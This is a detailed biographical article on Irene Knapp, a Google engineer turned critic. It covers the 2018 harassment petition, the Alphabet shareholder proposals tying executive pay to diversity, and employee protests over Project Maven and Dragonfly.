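# Irene Knapp: from Google engineer to public critic of the technology industry

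## Early software work, joining Google and the 2018 petition on workplace harassment

Irene Knapp is a software engineer who worked on advertising privacy at Google and became known for organizing employees there and publicly criticizing its management. In June 2018 they spoke at the annual meeting of Alphabet, Google's parent company, in favor of a proposal to tie executives' pay to progress on diversity. The Los Angeles Times had reported on the plan before the meeting in *Google employees push to tie Alphabet executives' pay to workplace diversity* (2018). Knapp left Google in September 2019, alleging retaliation. They are now Technology Director at Internet Safety Labs, a nonprofit that tests apps and websites for risks to users. Their biography at USENIX, an association that runs computing conferences, lists their pronouns as they/them and describes them as best known for "tech labor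 organizing efforts some years ago".

Some months before the Alphabet speech, Knapp helped write a petition about harassment inside Google. More than 2,500 colleagues signed it, and it led to a meeting between its organizers and senior executives.

### Before Google

Little about Knapp's earlier life is public. Decrypted's *Google Workers Rise Up* (2019), a Bloomberg podcast episode built around an interview with Knapp, introduced them as a self-taught engineer. Their biographies from USENIX and the Coworker Solidarity Fund, which gives money to workers who organize, cover nothing before Google and name no school, degree or previous employer.

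One possible trace of Knapp's earlier work is *direct-sqlite* (latest version 2024), a library for the programming language Haskell. A programmer called Irene Knapp wrote it and holds its copyright for the years 2012 to 2014. It is unconfirmed that this is the same person, because the library's documentation does not mention Google and Knapp's biographies do not mention Haskell. The copyright years end at about the time the Google engineer joined the company, which would fit one person changing jobs but could also be a coincidence.

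The direct-sqlite library lets Haskell programs use SQLite, a small database engine written in C that runs inside another program instead of on a separate server. Haskell and C lay out data differently in memory, so the library, known as a binding, exposes SQLite's C functions to Haskell and converts values in both directions. It passes text as UTF-8, the standard encoding that turns characters into bytes, and represents raw binary data, such as an image, as a ByteString, Haskell's type for a compact run of bytes. The author describes the package as "not very different" from its rivals, but says it fixes a few deficiencies and is slightly higher-level than an older binding, bindings-sqlite3, because it converts values for the programmer. According to its package file, direct-sqlite includes a copy of SQLite's source code, though a programmer can choose the system's copy instead.

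Other people have maintained the library since 2014. The copyright line names Knapp, then Janne Hellsten, Sergey Bushnyak in 2018 and Joshua Chia for 2022. Chia uploaded the latest version in January 2024. Twenty other packages depend on the library directly and 455 indirectly. *Irene Knapp*, an account page on Hackage, the main archive of Haskell packages, lists Knapp as a maintainer of several other packages, including ones for HTTP, FastCGI and captchas.

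### At Google

Later reports suggest that Knapp joined Google in the second half of 2014 or soon after. In June 2019, Roll Call's *Google workers, labor advocates confront parent Alphabet over practices* described them as an employee of more than four years, and Decrypted said almost five. By 2019 they were a senior software engineer. Decrypted said they worked on security and privacy projects, and the USENIX biography places them on the advertising privacy team. What they built there is not public, and they agreed to the podcast interview on condition of not discussing confidential work.

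Knapp was also a founding member of the steering committee of Trans At Google, according to the Coworker Solidarity Fund, which does not say when the committee was founded. Trans At Google is an employee resource group, a company-recognized network for staff who share an identity or background.

### The forums and the Damore memo

The petition is hard to understand without knowing about Google's internal forums, which were unusual even in Silicon Valley. In February 2018 Gizmodo published a long account of how they worked. Any employee could start a mailing list on any subject, and Google had more lists than employees, though many were abandoned. The company mostly left moderation to whoever ran a list. Staff also used an internal version of the social network Google Plus and a tool called Memegen for making and sharing memes. After a campus cafe labelled a dessert as containing "Free Tibet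 goji berries", the resulting argument ran to thousands of replies and became a company legend.

Google had reasons to support this. It expected staff not to discuss their work outside the office, so many ordinary conversations moved inside the company, and it encouraged them to challenge decisions, including the chief executive's. Liz Fong-Jones, a site reliability engineer (someone who keeps large services running) and a leading organizer, told Gizmodo that open criticism made the products better. In Fong-Jones's view, the trouble came when people argued in bad faith.

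In the summer of 2017 James Damore, a Google engineer, circulated a ten-page memo on several of these lists. Kowitt (2019), in *Inside Google's Civil War*, a report for Fortune, summarized the memo as arguing that biological differences, more than bias, explain why the industry has so few women, and that Google's diversity programs were themselves discriminatory. Gizmodo published the memo in August, and Google fired Damore for perpetuating stereotypes. He complained to the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that protects workers' right to discuss their conditions. A board memo recommended dismissing the complaint. Calou and Miller, two staff members of the labor group Coworker.org, explained on the blog OnLabor that the board accepted that parts of Damore's memo concerned working conditions but held that its stereotypes about women were not protected.

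The argument continued after Damore's dismissal. Google scheduled a town hall for August 10, 2017, and employees submitted and voted on questions through an internal system called Dory. Someone leaked the questions, and websites began naming the people who had asked them. Fortune (2017) reported that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, cancelled the meeting shortly before it was due to start, telling staff that colleagues were "concerned about their safety". The next day, a company spokesman promised to "find a better way" for employees to discuss the issues, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Google canceled all-hands meeting after employees were harassed online*. Knapp remembered Google cancelling the meeting about half an hour beforehand. Knapp told Decrypted that they were pleased Google had fired Damore but less pleased with how little it communicated internally afterwards.

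Leaks of this kind continued and contributed to doxxing, the publication of someone's personal details so that others can harass them. Employees told Gizmodo about a pattern they called baiting, in which a colleague would reply to a post about diversity with a string of provocative questions, claiming to be "just asking". If the author answered angrily, the colleague took a screenshot and sent it either to human resources or to an outside website whose readers would harass the author. Colin McMillen, a staff engineer, had written that he would not work with people who shared Damore's views. Human resources investigated for about two weeks and told McMillen to withdraw from hiring and promotion decisions, then called this a suggestion after McMillen's manager objected.

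Google denied taking sides. A spokesperson, Gina Scigliano, told Gizmodo that lively debate was part of the company's culture but that not everything was allowed, and that Google disciplined people "without any regard to the employee's political views". In January 2018, Damore and another dismissed engineer sued Google, alleging discrimination against white, conservative men. Their complaint included screenshots of internal posts. Knapp told the podcast Decrypted that it blacked out the names of people who agreed with the plaintiffs but showed those of Knapp's friends in full, and that many of them then turned up on harassment websites. The podcast presents this as the moment when Knapp and others began to act together.

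Other employees had started earlier. Fong-Jones told Kowitt that a group of targeted employees met Coworker.org in October 2017 to plan a campaign, because they had concluded that Google would not act without pressure from the press. In January 2018, Fong-Jones and 14 other current and former employees described the harassment to Wired. By spring, Reuters' *Google employees organize to fight cyberbullying at work* reported that about 100 US employees were organizing for tighter forum rules, paid staff to enforce them, penalties for leaking conversations, and some protection against insincere complaints to human resources. Reuters named Fong-Jones as a lead organizer and did not mention Knapp. Knapp did not start this wider campaign, but its aims overlapped with those of the petition, which Fong-Jones also backed.

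### The petition

The petition circulated in February 2018. According to Gizmodo's later report on the outcome, it demanded that executives reschedule the town hall on diversity, deal with the doxxing and harassment of employees, and be more open about how human resources handles complaints.

Business Insider names Knapp as a co-author of the petition. Knapp says "several of us" put it together, and it is not known who drafted which demand. Knapp told Decrypted that Google had some obligation to its staff over the harassment because it was part of a social change that the internet had made possible, and Google is a large part of the internet.

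Gizmodo reported more than 2,600 signatures and Business Insider more than 2,500. Either figure is roughly 3 percent of the 80,000 or so people Google then employed. That is a lot of signatures for an internal complaint about one's employer, particularly a complaint that people who speak up get targeted, but it is far from a majority. Google later told Kowitt that its activists were a small but vocal group whose opinions did not represent employees at large. The petition can't show whether that is true, because there is no count of the people who read it and disagreed.

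In March the organizers met several executives, including Ruth Porat, Alphabet's chief financial officer, and Danielle Brown, Google's vice president of diversity and inclusion. In agenda notes that Gizmodo quoted, the employees wrote that people who argued for diversity at Google had received death threats, had their locations exposed, and faced phishing attacks and professional sabotage. They wrote that colleagues now felt "unable to even discuss diversity and inclusion at Google" for fear of being next. Knapp told Decrypted "we did get a meeting", but Gizmodo does not list the employees who attended.

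### The June rules

Pichai announced new rules to the whole company in June 2018. They came in two parts.

The first was a revised workplace conduct policy. It gave a longer list of behavior that counts as harassment, explained how human resources investigates and resolves cases, and stated employees' right to discuss working conditions. 9to5Google, citing a Wall Street Journal report, reported that derogatory jokes and offensive images could now count as harassment, and that doxxing a colleague could lead to demotion or dismissal.

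The second part was a set of community guidelines, Google's first explicit rules for the forums. Under them, "trolling, name calling, and ad hominem attacks" would "not be tolerated," and employees were to avoid blanket statements about groups of people. Anyone could flag a post for human resources to review. The employees who already ran the lists had to moderate them, and Google promised them better tools later, such as the power to limit what an offender could post or see. New hires would get training in the rules, while existing staff had to read them on their own.

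Business Insider wrote that the petition led to the new rules. Gizmodo called them a response to months of employee pressure, which seems the safer description because Google had other reasons to act. Its own survey in January had found that employees thought company-wide discussions were growing less respectful. According to Damore's lawsuit, self-described conservatives at Google had also asked for clearer forum rules and protection from retaliation. Google said it wanted to provide clarity and boundaries while keeping its open culture.

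The petition's demand about human resources fared best, since employees now had a written account of how an investigation runs. Google also introduced a penalty for doxxing, but it can punish only leakers it can identify, and a workplace rule does nothing about the outside websites where the harassment took place. Employees told Gizmodo that they wanted more help for people whose details were already online. The town hall had still not been rescheduled. Gizmodo also interpreted the guidelines as failing to address baiting. A rule against it would be hard to write, because the guidelines urged employees to be curious in difficult conversations, and people who bait colleagues with questions will claim to be curious.

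Fong-Jones was cautiously pleased, telling Gizmodo, "I'm hopeful that we will see our culture improve over the next few months". Daniel Pittman, another Google engineer, granted that the policy was careful and sincere, but objected that it tried to make everyone feel safe whatever they believed, when some colleagues believed that Pittman should be dead. "I do not, and cannot, accept the implied equivalence of these viewpoints," Pittman wrote. This objection goes deeper than the complaint about missing measures, because better enforcement of neutral rules would not resolve it. After the November 2018 walkout over sexual harassment, Calou and Miller judged that Google had revised its code of conduct but made little progress on the campaign's other requests. They were not neutral, since their organization had advised the campaigners, but Gizmodo's list of what remained undone is consistent with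 their judgment.

Knapp does not seem to have treated the rules as a great victory. When Decrypted asked in 2019 what had changed most after two years of protest, they said that employees now understood the need to talk to one another. Earlier that year, they had told the Los Angeles Times (2019) that so many respected colleagues had left over diversity and ethics that they could justify staying only because "I still believe I can make a positive difference".

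Google kept tightening the rules. By May 2019, Kowitt reported, every online group had to have a trained moderator. Guidelines issued that August asked staff not to disrupt the workday with "a raging debate over politics or the latest news story", and Personnel Today reported that Google also planned to hire a dedicated moderation team, close to what the organizers had asked for in the spring of 2018. The Los Angeles Times' *How the Google walkout transformed tech workers into activists* (2019) quoted current and former staff who thought the company's newer policies could suppress activism. A spokeswoman said that Google had adopted many of them at employees' request. Labor law still protected talk about working conditions, and several employees wondered how a moderator would distinguish it from talk about politics.

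## Speaking to Alphabet's shareholders in 2018 and 2019

The petition had reached Google's executives. At Alphabet's annual shareholder meeting, which was webcast live, Knapp and their colleagues could also address the board of directors.

### How an employee came to address the board

A shareholder who wants something from a company can submit a shareholder proposal some months before the annual meeting. If the proposal meets the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, the company prints it with the board's reply in its proxy statement, the document that lists what shareholders will vote on. Under the rules in Alphabet's *Notice of 2018 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement* (2018), the company need not hold a vote if nobody appears at the meeting to present the proposal. The presenter gets a few minutes to speak in front of the directors,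 and an investor can give that time to an employee of the company.

In 2018, Zevin Asset Management, a Boston firm that describes itself as a socially responsible investor, was the lead filer of a proposal on executive pay. Knapp's known part that year was presenting it on the firm's behalf. Pat Miguel Tomaino, who directed the firm's socially responsible investing, said in a report carried by NDTV that Zevin had worried about "a lack of senior accountability" at Alphabet before the Damore memo appeared. *Google Employees Demand Action On Diversity* (McGirt, 2018) named Tariq Yusuf, a Google privacy engineer in Seattle, as one of a group who helped formulate the proposal.

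The proposal had almost no chance of passing. Alphabet's Class A shares carry one vote each, its Class B shares carry ten, and its Class C shares carry none. In March 2018 Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, held about 39 million Class B shares, which made up roughly 11 percent of the voting shares but carried 51 percent of the votes. Both men sat on the board, which recommended a vote against every shareholder proposal on the ballot. Saldanha (2020), in *Human Rights on the Ballot at Google*, counted 25 such proposals between 2017 and 2019. The board opposed all of them, and none won a majority.

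Investors file these proposals anyway because management can learn what other shareholders think from the size of a losing vote. Saldanha thought that a large enough minority can lead a board to change course some years later. Alphabet has kept its voting structure since Knapp's two speeches. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis by the data company sec-api.io, put support for a one-share, one-vote rule at 31 percent and estimated that it would have been 96 percent without the ten-vote shares.

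### What Zevin asked for

In the proposal, Zevin asked the board's compensation committee to report on whether it would be feasible to include "sustainability metrics", including the diversity of senior executives, in the performance measures that determine the chief executive's pay. Zevin defined sustainability as the way a company builds environmental and social considerations into its long-term strategy, and diversity as gender, racial and ethnic diversity. News reports described the proposal as a plan to tie executives' pay to diversity, but a winning vote would not have changed anyone's pay because the proposal only requested a report.

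Zevin Asset Management explained its reasons in a letter to other shareholders, *Shareholder Proposal Number 8* (2018). Over four years, the share of women in Google's workforce had risen from 30 to 31 percent, and the share of underrepresented people of color from 9 to 10 percent. Google's top 31 executives in 2016 included four women and one underrepresented person of color. Zevin blamed this on scattered initiatives with nobody senior in charge, and argued that executives would give a goal more attention if their pay depended on it. It also cited the harassment petition as a sign that managers were mishandling a crisis.

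Those workforce figures are the least flattering available. The Next Web's *Alphabet Inc. shareholders reject employee-backed diversity proposals* (2018) reported that women's share of technical jobs had grown from 17 to 20 percent in three years, and their share of leadership jobs from 21 to 25 percent. Both increases are still slow, but faster than one point in four years.

Zevin could also cite precedents at other companies. According to the Los Angeles Times, about 17 percent of annual bonuses at Microsoft depended on culture and leadership goals that included diversity, and Intel based part of its cash bonuses on hiring and retention. The firm took similar proposals to 12 technology companies that year, WRAL TechWire reported. EBay challenged the proposal, regulators let Apple leave it off the ballot, and Zevin withdrew it at Amazon on a technicality.

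### The speech of June 6, 2018

Knapp read a statement on behalf of Zevin and what they called "concerned employees". Other evidence supports some of the statement's six main claims much better than others.

Knapp's central complaint was that the lack of clear policies, and of senior executives accountable for them, "has left many of us feeling unsafe and unable to do our work". Google in effect conceded part of this when it issued new rules the same month.

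Knapp also said that employees and managers who did mentoring, outreach or community building had met "a disorganized array of responses, including formal reprimand". The passage, which Ragan's *Google parent faces backlash over rejecting diversity plan* quoted at length, contains no names or numbers. The investigation of Colin McMillen was over a forum post, not mentoring or outreach. Public evidence for the claim is thin, but the claim may well be true, since people who are reprimanded have good reasons to keep it private.

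The evidence on doxxing is much better. Knapp told shareholders that "the chilling effect of harassment and doxxing has impaired productivity and company culture". Employees' accounts in the press and the cancelled town hall both supported this, though nobody seems to have measured how much work Google lost to the harassment. Knapp gave an example about trust, saying that employees who wanted to help a colleague in trouble were now "forced to weigh the risks to ourselves before giving each other support".

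Knapp then called human resources' responses inadequate, "leaving minority communities unprotected". This criticism matched the petition's. Damore's supporters, on the other side of the dispute, believed that human resources favored their opponents.

The claim about products was the hardest to check. Meyer (2018), in *Google Employees and Investors Joined Forces to Demand More Diversity*, quoted Knapp as saying that weak leadership on diversity "fundamentally hurts the quality of products Alphabet can deliver to users". Zevin made the same point in its letter without naming a product. Knapp returned to the idea a year later with supporting research.

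Finally, Knapp said that the consulting firm McKinsey had found that companies in the top quarter for gender and racial diversity were more likely to earn above-average returns. This sentence comes almost word for word from the printed proposal, so the argument was Zevin's as much as Knapp's. It was also the part of the speech aimed most directly at investors.

### Does diversity raise profits?

McKinsey's 2015 report, *Diversity Matters*, found a correlation between diverse leadership and financial performance. This could arise because diverse leadership improves a business, because profitable companies can afford to recruit more widely, or because something else, such as being based in a large city, helps with both. The sentence Knapp read out described only a correlation ("more likely to have"), but it is a reason to change executives' pay only if diversity causes some of the better performance.

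In *McKinsey's Diversity Matters/Delivers/Wins Results Revisited* (2024), accounting professors Jeremiah Green and John Hand tried to reproduce the result. They could not repeat the original analysis exactly because McKinsey had not published the list of companies it used, so they used the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. They scored the racial and ethnic diversity of each company's executives in mid-2020, using McKinsey's type of measure, and compared it with the company's financial results from 2015 to 2019. They found no statistically significant relation between diversity and profit margins, sales growth, return on assets or shareholder returns.

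Green and Hand also objected that McKinsey's studies compared the diversity of executives with profits from earlier years. Executives can't have caused profits made before they arrived, so this design tests, if anything, whether success leads to diversity.

Green and Hand's paper does not prove that diversity has no effect on profit, since it covers only American companies, looks at race and ethnicity but not gender, and uses later years than the 2015 report. But the burden of proof was on those who claimed an effect, and after this paper it would be unwise to rely on McKinsey's figures as evidence of one. Knapp's complaints about harassment do not depend on those figures, because a company should protect its staff from death threats whether or not this raises its profit margins.

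### The replies

In a short written reply, Alphabet's board said that the company had long supported sustainability and diversity, and that Page had taken a salary of $1 a year since 2004 and declined all other pay. Page therefore had no performance-based pay that could be tied to a diversity measure.

The board's reading of the text was correct, because Zevin's request referred to "the CEO". The proposal's backers told reporters that they meant a wider group of senior executives, who received the large pay packages. The Los Angeles Times put three years of reported pay at $302 million for Sundar Pichai and $70.8 million for Ruth Porat, mostly in stock grants that did not depend on performance measures. Because the request mentioned only the CEO, the board could answer it as written and avoid the more interesting question of how the wider group was paid.

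The two main proxy advisers, firms that advise large investors on how to vote, disagreed about the proposal. Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) supported it. ISS seems to have objected more broadly to how Alphabet paid its executives, since it also opposed the re-election of two compensation committee members, John Doerr and Ram Shriram, partly over "a lack of performance-conditioned compensation". Glass Lewis recommended a vote against the proposal, saying that the company already considered such matters in its business decisions. Zevin had quoted Glass Lewis's own research in its letter, including a finding that 44 percent of companies in the S&P 100 and other leading indices linked some executive pay to a sustainability measure.

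Nobody on the stage answered Knapp directly. Later in the meeting, Eileen Naughton, Google's head of human resources, took a separate question about diversity and said the company had a "stated objective" of employing more women and minorities.

The National Center for Public Policy Research, a conservative think tank, submitted a rival proposal. It asked Alphabet to publish the minimum qualifications for its directors and a chart of each nominee's gender, race, skills and "ideological diversity". Justin Danhof, the center's general counsel, presented the proposal. In *Alphabet Shareholder Meeting*, Danhof (2018) said that diversity is "the sum of what they think, feel and believe", and that a board whose members think alike will oversee managers badly. He cited Damore's dismissal and said that many Google employees had emailed to thank him for saying what they were afraid to say at work.

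Danhof and Knapp wanted opposite things, but both told the board that Google's employees were afraid to speak. More public testimony supported Knapp's account. The board replied to Danhof that it already considered diversity of perspective when choosing directors.

### Counting the 2018 vote

Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2018), the SEC filing that gives the results, lists the Zevin proposal as a "sustainability metrics report". The proposal received 8.7 percent support, with 57.9 million votes in favor and 605.5 million against. Danhof's proposal received 2 percent.

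Those totals include the founders' votes. We can estimate how the other shareholders voted by assuming that Page and Brin voted all their shares against the proposal, and that they held the same number on the record date in April as in late March, when Alphabet listed their holdings. Alphabet keeps individual ballots confidential, so the first assumption can't be confirmed, but it would be strange for two directors to vote against their own board's recommendation.

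Together they held 39.24 million Class B shares, worth 392.4 million votes. Subtracting these from the 605.5 million votes against leaves 213 million. Of the remaining 270.9 million votes, 57.9 million, or 21.4 percent, were in favor. Eric Schmidt, the former executive chairman, held another 42.8 million Class B votes. Excluding those too, on the same assumptions, raises the figure to about 25 percent.

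Founder control made the Zevin proposal's defeat certain, but it was not the only reason for it. The founders' shares would have defeated the proposal by about 59 percent to 41 even if every other vote had supported it, but nearly four in five of the other votes also went against it. A proposal at the same meeting to give every share one vote got 29 percent overall, but about 71 percent with the founders excluded on the same assumptions, so in that case the founders did overrule most other investors.

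"I very much felt heard by stockholders," Knapp said afterward, according to WRAL TechWire. One in five votes from outside the founders is a respectable result for an employee-backed proposal that the board opposed. Other shareholder proposals did better that day, including one for a report on the gender pay gap.

### The second proposal, June 19, 2019

Zevin tried again the following year, and this time Knapp helped with the writing. The Los Angeles Times' *Google workers, shareholders ‘sounding the alarm’ on diversity* reported that a handful of employees had drafted the text with Silicon Valley Rising, a coalition of unions and community groups. Several other investment firms co-filed. "We believe executives are out to lunch on several key social risks," Tomaino told the newspaper.

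The new version closed the gap that the board had used. It covered "senior executives" instead of only the chief executive, and mentioned the vesting conditions on stock awards as well as performance measures. The supporting argument was also broader, citing the November 2018 walkout, the low pay of subcontracted cleaners, drivers and cafeteria workers, and the effect of Google's property deals on local housing.

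The board could no longer rely on Page's salary. In its reply, Alphabet (2019) said that the compensation committee already considered executives' performance against "these types of strategic goals". If so, the company was doing some of what Zevin wanted, but it didn't publish the goals or how much they counted, so outside investors couldn't check the claim.

Neither Page nor Brin attended the meeting, in Sunnyvale, California. Knapp told those present that the "long-term human capital risks" of the previous year's speech were no longer long-term. "Nearly all of the people that I admired as thought leaders" had since left Google, they said in remarks reported by NECN, and many had written in their resignation letters of "the company's betrayal of its stated values". This is one person's account of their own circle, so it can't show that Google was losing staff faster than before. But it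 was reasonable to tell investors about it, because a company can lose influential people without any visible change in overall turnover.

Other employees also spoke, and one presented a proposal about Google's search plans for China. Abril (2019) reported in *Alphabet Executives Confronted By Frustrated Employees at Shareholder Meeting* that Max Kapczynski, of Alphabet's health company Verily, told the meeting it had not been easy to come because his employer could dismiss him at any time.

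Support for the Zevin proposal rose slightly. Alphabet's *Form 8-K* (2019) lists 63.8 million votes for and 592.8 million against, or 9.7 percent in favor. Excluding the founders' votes, support was about 24 percent, up from 21. The sponsors had hoped that a year of bad headlines would produce a larger increase. Shareholders worried about the walkout had a more direct option on the same ballot, a request for a report on sexual harassment, which got almost 18 percent.

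### Biased AI and the people who build it

Knapp also had a better argument for the claim about products. According to the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the social effects of artificial intelligence, Knapp cited the institute's work connecting bias in AI to the industry's lack of diversity. That work was most likely *Discriminating Systems* (2019), which Sarah Myers West, Meredith Whittaker and Kate Crawford had published two months earlier.

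West, Whittaker and Crawford argued that the two problems make each other worse. The people who build an AI system decide what it is for, which data it learns from, how it sorts people into categories and which mistakes to test for. If nearly all of them come from similar backgrounds, they are less likely to notice failures that affect other people. Their products then treat women and minorities worse, and companies that treat those groups badly as employees find it harder to recruit the people who would have noticed. They recommended, among other things, tying executives' incentives to the hiring and retention of underrepresented groups, which is why the study suited Knapp's purpose.

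*Discriminating Systems* reviews a large body of earlier research, which provides good evidence that women and Black workers were scarce in AI and that several commercial systems made more errors about women or people with darker skin. The evidence connecting the two is weaker. Testing whether a more diverse team builds a fairer system would require comparing systems built by different teams for the same task, which the review did not do. A diverse team working with skewed data could still produce a skewed product. Whittaker also had a stake in the dispute, as a Google employee and an organizer of the walkout. It is plausible that more diverse teams would build fairer systems, and Knapp had reason to raise this with the board of a company that sells AI, but the research did not establish how much a change in hiring would improve the products.

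Knapp also spoke at a rally that Silicon Valley Rising had organized outside the meeting, telling the protesters that employees should have been part of the discussion from the start instead of having to protest. In an interview with Roll Call, Knapp said that employees from marginalized backgrounds could have warned the company about many of its "major disasters", and that many had tried. The organizers wanted an employee on Alphabet's board, which would have given employees a formal way to raise such warnings, but the proposal got less than 2 percent of the vote.

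### What Alphabet did later

A proposal for a report on sustainability metrics returned to the ballot in June 2020, and the board opposed it again. Starting in 2022, Alphabet made several senior executives eligible for an annual bonus of up to $2 million, based on their contribution to social and environmental goals. This went further than the feasibility study Zevin had asked for. It is unclear whether the proposals influenced this decision, since many other large companies had adopted similar bonuses by then.

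In 2020 Pichai had promised to increase the share of Google's leaders from underrepresented groups by 30 percent within five years. In February 2025 the company told employees that it would no longer set such hiring targets. It said it was reviewing its diversity programs in light of recent court decisions and President Trump's executive orders, which affected Google as a federal contractor. That month Alphabet also dropped from its annual report a sentence, used in earlier years, about making diversity, equity and inclusion part of everything the company did.

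## Maven, Dragonfly and the decision to leave Google in 2019

Knapp left Google three months after their second speech to shareholders. In a farewell post, they partly blamed their loss of trust on controversial projects that the company had kept secret from most of its staff. Two such projects, Maven for the Pentagon and Dragonfly for China, set off large protests inside Google in 2018, though Knapp led neither campaign.

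### Project Maven

Project Maven was a Pentagon program that used AI to help analyze drone footage. Google became a subcontractor in 2017. Kowitt reported that most employees learned about it only in 2018, after a colleague wrote an unsanctioned post on the company's internal social network. Executives told worried staff that the work was defensive. Some employees feared that it would eventually make drone strikes more lethal, and that more military contracts would follow.

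Several senior engineers had already objected to Maven through internal channels when a group of employees wrote to Sundar Pichai asking him to cancel it. Nearly 5,000 people eventually signed the letter. Organizers made sure someone asked about Maven every week at TGIF, the all-hands meeting where anyone could question executives. They also counted the colleagues who resigned over it, and a few employees refused to interview job candidates. Laura Nolan, an engineer in Ireland, quit. She said her work would have enabled later stages of Maven.

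At a TGIF in March 2018, an employee said she had left the Department of Defense to avoid contributing to military technology, and asked how she could tell management that Maven was not okay. Sergey Brin replied that being able to ask the question there was itself a powerful voice. Executives were offering to hear employees' objections, but the organizers wanted them to change the decision.

In June 2018 Google announced that it would not renew the contract. Most of the activists considered this a win. Pichai played down their influence, saying later that year that "we don't run the company by referendum" and that he had listened to the people who actually build AI. The two accounts may be compatible, since senior engineers were among the first to object. The timing also strongly suggests that the protest had some effect.

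### The AI principles, 2018 to 2026

Google published a set of AI principles along with the decision on Maven. They listed seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias, and four kinds of application that the company would not pursue. These included weapons and other technology meant mainly to "cause or directly facilitate injury to people", and surveillance that violated "internationally accepted norms".

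Kelleher (2018) took a skeptical view in the headline *Google Makes a Vague Pledge to Limit Work on Artificial Intelligence*, and the wording of the pledge did leave a lot open. Software that sorts drone footage is a tool for watching people, and whether it "directly" facilitates injury depends on what the military does with the results. The pledge may not have barred Maven itself. Google also said it would keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue.

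In February 2025, less than seven years after making the pledge, Google removed its promises about weapons and surveillance, according to Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). In a blog post explaining the new principles, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's AI lab DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, cited global competition for leadership in AI and argued that companies and governments with democratic values should build AI that "supports national security".

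In that post, *Responsible AI*, Google still promised to respect widely accepted principles of international law and human rights, and to assess whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its risks. In 2018 it had promised a similar assessment for technologies that might cause harm in general, but had ruled out weapons whatever their benefits. The new principles dropped that exclusion.

*Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that the US Department of War (the Pentagon) named Google on May 1, 2026 as one of eight companies with agreements on using AI in classified networks. That October, Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, left DeepMind over its military contracts, according to *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026).

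### Project Dragonfly

In August 2018, two months after the Maven decision, The Intercept revealed that Google was building a search engine for China, code-named Dragonfly, that would block information on topics such as human rights and democracy. Google had run a search engine in China until 2010, when it pulled out after hackers attacked the company. Brin spoke at the time of "earmarks of totalitarianism" in the country. Some employees saw that withdrawal as a defining moment for Google and were dismayed by the reversal. Others supported going back. Pichai argued that a company whose mission was to serve everyone would naturally think about users in China.

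The secrecy angered people as much as the censorship did. Fortune (2018) reported that about 1,400 employees signed a letter saying they lacked the information to make ethical decisions about their own work and asking for "a seat at the table". Google replied that Dragonfly was exploratory and therefore still confidential. Pichai told staff that the company had always had confidential projects, but that people had been more likely to hear about them when it was smaller. Even if true, that is a poor answer to employees who had contributed indirectly to Dragonfly without knowing what they were working on.

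Jack Poulson, a senior research scientist, resigned and wrote to a US Senate committee calling for more transparency and oversight. He believed he was the sixth or seventh person to cite Dragonfly as a reason for quitting. In November 2018 employees published an open letter against the project, warning that giving the Chinese government ready access to user data would make Google "complicit in oppression and human rights abuses" (Morris, 2018).

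Dragonfly ended more gradually than Maven. By the end of 2018, Google had told everyone on the project that it was reassigning them. In December, Pichai told Congress that there were no plans "right now" to launch search in China, which left room for a revival. TechNode's *Alphabet employees blast policies on contractors and China at shareholder meeting* reports that employees later gave the press evidence that work had continued.

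The doubts came up at the June 2019 shareholder meeting where Knapp spoke about executive pay. Tyler Holsclaw, another Google employee, presented a proposal asking Alphabet to publish an assessment of how censored search in China could affect human rights. Azzad Asset Management, a socially responsible investment firm, led the filing, and Open MIC, a nonprofit that organizes shareholder campaigns at technology and media companies, developed the text. The sponsors asked for the assessment by October 30, while any product would still be in development, because they thought a review after launch would come too late.

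The nonprofit Open MIC announced in *Employees and Shareholders Join Forces at Alphabet Annual Meeting* that the presenter would read from a statement by an anonymous colleague who had grown up in China. The colleague, a second child born under the one-child policy, feared becoming complicit in abuses there and asked the board for a "postmortem", the engineers' term for a review of what went wrong. The proposal failed.

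In July 2019 a senior Google executive said the company had "terminated" Dragonfly. Amnesty International's *Google must fully commit to never censor search in China* welcomed the statement as the clearest confirmation so far but pressed for a permanent commitment.

### Knapp's part in the two campaigns

There is no public evidence that Knapp organized against either project. It is unconfirmed whether they signed the Maven letter, the August letter on Dragonfly or the open letter that November. They did explain their objections publicly, mostly in their interview with Decrypted, recorded in May 2019.

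Like most of their colleagues, Knapp learned about Maven from leaks. Knapp said that most people associate military drones with bombs, but that as an engineer they thought of surveillance, because a drone can watch an entire city at once. "I don't think any government deserves that level of power," they said. This objection would apply even to a drone program that never fired a weapon. Knapp added that they would have joined a defense contractor if they had wanted to work for one.

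Knapp also suspected that Maven had not really ended, citing a "strong feeling" that the military might have hired a startup to do the same work on Google's public cloud service. One of the podcast's hosts called this "pretty damning", which was too strong, since Knapp offered no evidence. Google declined to comment. Its top lawyer, Kent Walker, had said that the company let the contract expire and worked with the Pentagon on a transition consistent with its principles, which neither confirms nor rules out Knapp's suspicion.

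The principles made such an arrangement easier to defend. Google said in 2018 that when it judged a potentially harmful use, it would consider whether it was selling a general-purpose tool or building a custom one. Renting out ordinary computing power would therefore raise less concern than a contract like Maven, even if the customer used it for similar work.

Knapp learned about Dragonfly from the press too, and was "frankly shocked". They recalled a version of its results page for a search on Tiananmen Square, where Chinese troops killed pro-democracy protesters in 1989. As Knapp remembered it, the first result called the event a myth. They conceded that showing the world neutrally was not the only moral choice for a search engine, but said Google had consistently done so and built its reputation on it. They worried about whom people could trust if Google's results stopped being reliable.

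Knapp joined the November 2018 walkout over sexual harassment but did not start it, and credited it to people they had worked with little before. They described coming down from a remote part of the campus with a sign that read "Not OK Google". When managers put out bagels and coffee, Knapp first took it as a joke about a catered revolution, but later decided it was a common management tactic for making dissent look officially approved. Some of the walkout's organizers similarly complained that executives had embraced the protest without meeting most of its demands.

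### Whittaker and Stapleton

In an April 2019 open letter, two of those organizers, Meredith Whittaker and Claire Stapleton, accused Google of retaliating against them for organizing. Kowitt (2019) reported the accusations for Fortune in *Employees Accuse Google of Retaliating Against Them for Their Organizing Efforts*.

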